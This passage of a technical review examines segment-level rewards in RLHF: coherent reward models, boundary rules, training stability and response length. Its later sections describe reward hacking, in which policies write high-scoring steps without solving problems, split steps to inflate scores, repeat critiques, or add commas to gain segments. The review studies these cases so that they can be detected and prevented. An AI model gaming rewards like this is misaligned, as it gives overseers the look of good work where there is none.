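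The full loss adds 0.1 times the smoothness term and 0.01 times the lookahead term for both responses in a pair. The method needs no new labels or changes to the network. The two terms have the same form as standard losses for a value function, so Nikulkov describes reward models as value functions in disguise.

### The same total under any cut

Suppose a boundary rule ends segments after tokens $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m$, where $b_m = K$ is the end of the response, and let $b_0 = 0$. If each segment's reward is the change in score across it, the total is

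$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(R_{b_j} - R_{b_{j-1}}\big) = R_K - R_0$$

The scores at inner boundaries cancel when the segment rewards are added, as in Qiu's equally weighted sum, so a response gets the same total reward whether it is cut into sentences, entropy segments or fixed windows. Nikulkov sets $R_0$, the score before the response begins, to zero.

For example, someone asks for the capital of Australia and its population, and the model answers "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney. It has about two million people." The real population is about half a million. Here are five invented scores along the way:

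| Text so far ends with | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The capital is | 0.1 |
| Canberra, | 0.8 |
| not Sydney. | 0.9 |
| It has about | 0.9 |
| two million people. | 0.3 |

Cutting at the end of the first sentence gives rewards of 0.9 and −0.6, and cutting after "The capital is" gives 0.1 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 0.3. Yin's method, which averages the plain scores at the cuts, would give the response 0.6 with the first cut and 0.2 with the second, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

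The equation holds for any five numbers, even if the reward model is poor. Qiu's failed swap also used differences between a whole-response model's scores. If all sentences counted equally, those differences added up to the ordinary whole-response reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The policy still learned very little, so keeping the total unchanged isn't enough to ensure that the policy learns well.

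The differences between consecutive scores are meaningful if the scores are coherent, meaning that each one is the expected final score given the response so far. The expected change across the next segment is then zero, and a segment earns a positive reward only when it raises the expected final score.

### How coherent the scores become

The table compares ordinary reward models with coherent ones trained on the same data. "Halfway" is each model's accuracy when it is given only the first half of both responses.

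| Base model | Ordinary, full response | Coherent, full response | Ordinary, halfway | Coherent, halfway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on partial responses rose sharply, while accuracy on full ones barely fell. Nikulkov's headline improvement, from 50% to 88.9%, compares two different models, and the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model already reached 60.1%. The extra terms need small weights, because accuracy on full responses fell to 72.8% with a lookahead weight of 1.0 and no smoothness term.

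The size of the improvement depends on the data. When Nikulkov trained and tested Llama models on HH-RLHF, halfway accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.1%, and on UltraFeedback it rose from 52.6% to 76.1%.

The scores still aren't exact expectations. Final scores tended to move further in the direction the earlier scores already indicated, so the earlier scores were not extreme enough. Rewards based on differences would therefore give early segments too little credit and later ones too much. The score also often jumps at the special token that ends a response, because that token rules out further errors or corrections, and the last segment would receive that jump regardless of its content.

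ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, is the closest test of whether a coherent model can score at cuts it never trained on. The coherent model was trained only on whether each final answer was right, and Nikulkov then compared its scores at the ends of steps. Its average F1 score was 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best rival trained on the same kind of label. Models of similar size trained on step labels scored between 26.6 and 73.5. A coherent model trained on general preferences scored only 23.7, so these results don't show that preference data alone teaches a model to judge reasoning steps.

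### PPO without segment rewards

In Nikulkov's PPO experiments, the coherent model gives a single reward at the end of the response, rather than one per segment, and also serves as the value function. With the settings used, the advantage of the token after position $k$ is roughly $R_K - R_k$, the final score minus the model's estimate of that score just before the token. This uses the intermediate scores without requiring a boundary rule.

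The coherent version's policy was about as good as one from ordinary PPO. Gemini 3 Pro compared the two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the coherent version's answer 33.7% of the time and the ordinary version's 34.3%. The rest were ties or cases where its preference depended on the order.

The main benefit was efficiency. Using the coherent model unchanged for both jobs reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The policy in the Gemini comparison came from a different version that trained a small set of extra weights for the value function. That version saved as much memory but was 2% slower than ordinary PPO. Nikulkov tested the faster version only with scores from a separate reward model, and it did about as well as ordinary PPO.

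A coherent model is also useful as a value function from the first step, whereas an ordinary one took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Nikulkov leaves giving separate rewards along the response to future work, so no one has yet trained a policy by cutting such a model's scores in several ways.

### What the boundary still changes

In the Canberra example, the choice of cut changes which words are penalized. Suppose each token is credited with the reward for its own segment and all later ones, as in Qiu's method. With the sentence cut, the false number, "two million", gets −0.6. With the cut after "The capital is", it gets +0.2 because it shares a segment with the right answer.

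Over many samples this partly evens out. A token in segment $j$ receives $R_K - R_{b_{j-1}}$, and the subtracted score depends only on text before that segment. In the simplest policy gradient, subtracting such a score doesn't change the average direction of the update, as long as the boundary rule doesn't use later text. The cuts then affect how noisy the updates are and how much data training takes. PPO's clipping and its discount $\lambda$ on later rewards complicate this.

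Noise also limits how short a segment can usefully be. If the score at each boundary has an independent error of about 0.1, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.14, whether the segment is one token or fifty. That would hide the effect of a filler word, which might change the expected score by 0.01, but not that of a useful sentence, which might change it by 0.5. Nikulkov therefore suggests combining token differences into rewards for sentences or steps. With an ordinary reward model the errors can be several points, which would explain why differences between sentences worked so badly in Qiu's swap.

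Even an accurate score can give awkward rewards if a cut comes too early. When Nikulkov's model scored "It is Rome" as an answer to a question about Italy's capital, the score fell during "It is", apparently because the model gives direct answers higher scores, and rose sharply at "Rome". A fixed window that ended after "is" would penalise the opening and give the next segment all the credit for the answer.

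### Accuracy under different boundary rules

No published study appears to train reward models with several boundary rules on one preference dataset and compare their accuracy. Yin and colleagues report only how well the trained policies performed. Qiu and colleagues report reward model accuracy, but sentences were the only segments they tested that were longer than a token and shorter than a full response.

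Li and colleagues come closest with their tests of partial responses, which they repeated on UltraFeedback. They argue that entropy cuts did better because accuracy depends mainly on where the text is cut. But the two rival methods seem to have used both fixed-length segments and different ways of calculating the score, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of the scoring. Li and colleagues also used existing whole-response models without retraining them for each cutting rule.

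With a coherent reward model, part of the missing comparison would take little compute. Researchers could score each response once, read off the scores at sentence ends, entropy spikes and every tenth token, and check how well each set of partial scores predicts the preferred response. Comparing the segment rewards would be harder, because their total is the same under every cutting rule and preference data has no labels for individual segments.

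## How the cut affects training stability and response length

The choice of cut may affect training stability even when it doesn't change a response's total reward. S2T-RLHF (Chen et al., July 2026) attributes erratic training partly to dividing a noisy preference label too finely. It treats the sentence as the stable unit and allows only limited adjustments to the tokens inside it.

### Bargaining over one score

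S2T-RLHF divides a whole-response score in two stages. To estimate a sentence's influence, it creates up to three copies of the response, each with one word deleted from that sentence, and scores them all. It then uses a regression to relate the changes in score to the changes in the model's internal representation of the sentence. The result is an influence vector $v_i$, which is longer if small edits to sentence $i$ change the score more.

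The sentences then "bargain" over the response's score. The method looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ such that

$$u_i = \sum_j (v_i^\top v_j)\,\beta_j, \qquad u_i\,\beta_i = 1$$

and sentence $i$ receives the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution is simply $u_i = \lVert v_i \rVert$. Two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 would get 75% and 25%. With equal coefficients they would get 90% and 10%, so bargaining keeps one sentence from taking nearly everything.

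In this simple case, a sentence's share depends on how strongly it affects the score, not on whether it raises or lowers it, so a sentence with a damaging error could get the largest share of a good response's reward.

In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. PPO then uses these shares to adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

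Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the clip keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 2, every token's advantage is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the response's. Tokens can therefore get different amounts of credit, but the sign is always the same as the response's.

The method took 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for standard PPO. Most of the extra time went into estimating each sentence's influence.

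### What the stability measurements show

Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH-RLHF with four versions of the reward. "Sentence only" spreads each sentence's share of the reward evenly over its tokens. "Token only" gives every sentence an equal share and adjusts how it is divided among the tokens. The table shows, in thousandths, the average change in PPO's objective from one logged step to the next and the policy's average drift from the starting model.

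| Reward | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | Drift, steps 0–1,000 | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | 11.34 | 11.06 | 4.05 | 5.23 |
| Sentence only | 1.32 | 8.70 | 3.72 | 6.19 |
| Token only | 6.22 | 9.52 | 4.55 | 9.02 |
| Sentence, then token | 1.01 | 7.19 | 4.18 | 8.37 |

Early in training, the objective changed 88% less with sentence shares than with whole-response reward, but by the end it changed only 21% less. It was also steadier with token-only reward than with whole-response reward in both periods, which doesn't fit the claim that fine division destabilises training. The claim fits drift better, since the token-only policy moved furthest from the starting model. But the full method drifted nearly as far, and a policy may also drift further because it is learning more.

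The figures are averages over three runs, and the published uncertainties are far larger than most of the differences between the figures. For sentence-only reward in the early period, for example, the change in the objective is 1.32 ± 22.01. The 22.01 can't be the standard deviation across three runs, because the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most 1.73 times their mean. It probably describes variation between steps, in which case the table doesn't show how much the runs differed.

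The token-only version is also a flawed test of fineness because giving every sentence an equal share overweights the tokens in short sentences. If a response has one sentence of 5 tokens and one of 45, each token in the short sentence gets five times the average weight before clipping, and each token in the long one gets 0.56 times the average. Chen and colleagues also tried making each sentence's share proportional to its length, which removes this imbalance. With the same token network, the early change in the objective fell from 6.22 to 2.29. Much of the instability they attribute to token rewards may therefore come from the equal shares.

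It is also unclear whether sentences give better responses than tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%. With a separate reward model as the judge, however, the token-only version did worse than the sentence-only version.

Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate from its usual 0.000003 to as much as 0.00001. Token-only reward drifted fastest at the higher rates. In one run at the highest rate, two other methods that divide reward finely, SCAR and an attention-based one, had negative average rewards for much of training, while S2T-RLHF stayed stable. This is the clearest example of fine division destabilizing training, but it comes from a single run. S2T-RLHF also limits how far any token's advantage can move, which may have kept it stable regardless of the unit used to divide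 reward.

### Why denser reward can lower or raise the noise

Yin and colleagues argue for dense reward on the usual grounds that a single final reward often increases the variance of the policy gradient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents step rewards as a way to reduce variance, but warns that they can teach a policy to write plausible steps instead of valid ones. Chen and colleagues agree that a single final reward is noisy, but disagree about what happens as the response is cut into smaller pieces.

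A simplified calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a response has $K$ segments of equal length, whose true values vary independently and together have variance $\sigma^2$. Each token gets credit for its own segment and all later ones, so on average it receives $(K+1)/2$ segment rewards. If every segment score also has an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, the average variance of a token's total reward is

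$$V(K) = \frac{K+1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \tau^2\right)$$

More segments reduce the first part of the variance, because tokens no longer get credit or blame for text that came before them, but they also add more scoring errors. The variance is lowest when $K = \sigma/\tau$. If the error in each score, $\tau$, is a tenth of $\sigma$, the best number of segments is 10, which gives a variance of $0.605\sigma^2$, compared with $1.01\sigma^2$ for 1 segment or 100.

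The calculation ignores PPO's value function, which removes some of this noise, and assumes that short segments are as hard to score as long ones. It supports a unit of intermediate size, but not sentences in particular. None of the stability measures above is gradient variance, and the smaller advantage norms in MA-RLHF may only reflect how MA-RLHF counts groups.

Experiments on mathematical reasoning provide some evidence that very short segments add noise. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LESS, a method that looks for runs of predictable tokens that recur across several solutions to a problem. It strengthens runs found only in correct solutions and weakens those found only in wrong ones. With a minimum run length of three tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated markedly during training. A minimum of five tokens gave the steadiest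 training and the highest final accuracy, while seven slowed learning.

### Answer lengths under different cuts

Yin and colleagues measured the average length of answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters.

| Reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 1,473 | 1,271 | 1,221 |
| Token | 1,940 | 1,687 | 1,744 |
| Whole response | 2,164 | 1,542 | 2,218 |
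| Entropy segment | 2,257 | 1,795 | 2,264 |
| Punctuation | 2,626 | not tested | not tested |

Every policy produced longer answers than its starting model. With Phi-3-mini, answers were 21% longer under punctuation cuts than under whole-response reward, but only 4% longer under entropy cuts. On the hard queries of Arena-Hard, the entropy policy's answers were 5% shorter than the whole-response policy's.

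Token-level reward, which uses the smallest unit, gave the shortest answers with Phi-3-mini and Llama, but not with Phi-3.1-mini, so length doesn't always increase as segments get smaller.

### A mean for the reward model, a sum for PPO

One possible reason for longer answers is a mismatch between the two stages of Yin and colleagues' method. The reward model learns to predict preferences from the mean of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum. Consider two responses to the same prompt:

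| Response | Segments | Score of each | Mean | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Long | 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

The reward model ranks the short response higher, but PPO gets more reward from the long one. Sharing each segment's reward among its tokens doesn't help, because the total stays the same.

The strength of this incentive depends on the overall level of the segment scores, which training doesn't determine. Adding 0.1 to every segment score raises both responses' means by 0.1, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change, but it adds 1.0 to the short response's sum and 1.5 to the long one's.

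Centring reduces the mismatch by subtracting a typical score from every segment. In this example, it restores the right order only when the typical score is above 0.15. At 0.20, the sums become 1.00 for the short response and 0.75 for the long one, so the short response has the higher total again. At 0.10, they become 2.00 and 2.25, and the long response still has the higher total. Location-aware normalisation does the same with a different typical score for each part of the response.

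Yin and colleagues estimate the average scores from 60,000 examples of preference data before PPO begins. If the policy improves until most of its segments score above those averages, extra segments will again raise the total reward.

The link between the mismatch and the longer answers is an inference, and some of Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch isn't the main cause. Subtracting one average from all segments barely changed the average answer length, which was 2,420 characters with this centring and 2,446 without any. Length also varied widely under the same entropy cuts, depending on how each segment's reward was assigned to its tokens. Answers averaged 2,666 characters when a single token received the reward, 2,257 when the tokens shared it, and 1,795 when every token received the full reward. The first two methods differed even though they give a response the same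 total reward. Length varied more across these three methods than across boundary rules.

Yin and colleagues' explanation is that long responses tend to contain a few segments with very negative scores. These penalties have too little effect when applied to one token and too much when repeated on every token.

The evidence against summing rewards is stronger in mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for each step of a solution. When they summed these rewards, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without going on to solve the problem.

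Cheng and colleagues then based credit on the lowest-scoring step, so that adding good steps could no longer raise the total. This version reached 49.3%, although the policy began exploiting the reward in another way at training step 270. They trained their reward model on human labels for each step, so the earlier collapse shows that summing step rewards is risky, but not how often it would cause a collapse with preference data.

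### When a policy changes its own segments

A policy could also produce more segments without writing much more text. Under Yin and colleagues' punctuation rule, "Boil eggs for nine minutes, then cool them." has two segments, while "Boil, for nine minutes, eggs, then, cool them." has five. If every segment scored 0.2, the extra commas would raise the total from 0.4 to 1.0. The reward model might give the fragments lower scores, but it isn't directly trained to penalize the commas themselves.

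To add segments under entropy cuts, the policy would need to write text after which the segmenting model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Rare words, lists of names or a sudden change of subject might do this. Freezing the segmenting model doesn't prevent it, because the policy still controls the text.

At the strength Yin and colleagues used (0.01), the drift penalty only weakly discourages unusual text. Suppose the starting model gave a comma a probability of 1% and the policy now writes it almost every time. The penalty is then $0.01 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.05. After normalisation, segment rewards typically vary by about 1, so an extra segment that scores slightly above average would easily outweigh the penalty.

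Nobody seems to have reported a policy in preference training that adds commas or odd words for this reason. The documented cases come from related settings, mostly mathematics, and go in both directions.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that marks the steps of its own solutions. When 40% of the reward came from the share of correct steps, the policy began to split simple operations into many small steps. Three correct steps and one wrong one give a share of 75%, but splitting the correct steps into nine raises it to 90% without fixing the mistake. Under another scheme, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step, which earned the full step reward if it was judged correct.

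Cheng and colleagues also saw a policy that wrote one very long step. They had subtracted an average reward from each step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. If two solutions both earn 0.6 and the average is 0.1, a two-step solution ends up with a total of 0.4 and a five-step one with 0.1. Centring segment scores in preference training could likewise encourage fewer segments whenever new ones tend to score below average.

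*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model to write critiques of responses and rewards it when they resemble people's critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its outputs became very long. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgment fell. The remedy was to instruct the program that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

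Researchers could look for similar behaviour in segment-level RLHF by tracking the number of segments per 100 tokens during training. A steady rise without better answers, or a fall to one or two segments per response, would be a warning sign.

### When falling entropy moves the cuts

If the cuts depend on the entropy of the policy being trained, the segments can change during training even when the text doesn't. In the egg example, the three segments begin at entropies of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8, all above the cutoff of 1.75. If every entropy fell by 20%, only the first two would stay above the cutoff, leaving two segments. If they fell by 30%, the whole response would be one segment, and segment-level reward would become whole-response reward.

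Entropy does fall this much in training, at least on tasks with checkable answers. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes a rapid drop in entropy as a frequent problem in such training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), updates push entropy down strongly for the first 50 steps before it levels off. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell 63% over 250 steps, from 0.188 to 0.070.

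*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has the most relevant measurement, because it tracks entropy on a fixed set of prompts. As a Qwen model trained, its entropy over the words of those prompts fell, and it fell more for competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than for general instructions.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that efforts to prevent entropy collapse can instead cause an "entropy explosion", and a fixed cutoff would then produce too many segments. Preference training may be less prone to both problems. Chen and colleagues saw no entropy collapse in their main experiments, which used a drift penalty.

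A frozen segmenter like Yin and colleagues' avoids these shifts, but the number of segments can still change as the policy's writing changes. For example, if the policy learns to use more stock phrases, its responses will be more predictable to the frozen model, which will make fewer cuts.

A percentile cutoff instead starts segments at a set share of the response's tokens, the ones with the highest entropy. In the egg example, a cutoff at the top 30% would keep all three segments after any uniform fall in entropy, because the order of the entropies doesn't change. LESS sets its cutoff this way, using entropies from the policy that wrote the solutions. LESS tests only one percentile, so its results don't show how much the choice matters.

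A percentile threshold keeps the number of cuts steady but not their positions. If the policy's entropy falls more at some tokens than at others, the ranking can change and move the cuts. The cuts in one sentence also depend on the rest of the response, since adding several unpredictable tokens at the end can push earlier ones out of the top 30%. And a response made entirely of stock phrases gets as many cuts as a varied one of the same length, even if the policy is confident about every token.

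A frozen model and a percentile cutoff can be used together, and the policy could then add segments only by writing more tokens. It could still move the cuts by changing its wording, and the mismatch between mean and sum would still reward longer answers whenever the extra segments scored above zero.
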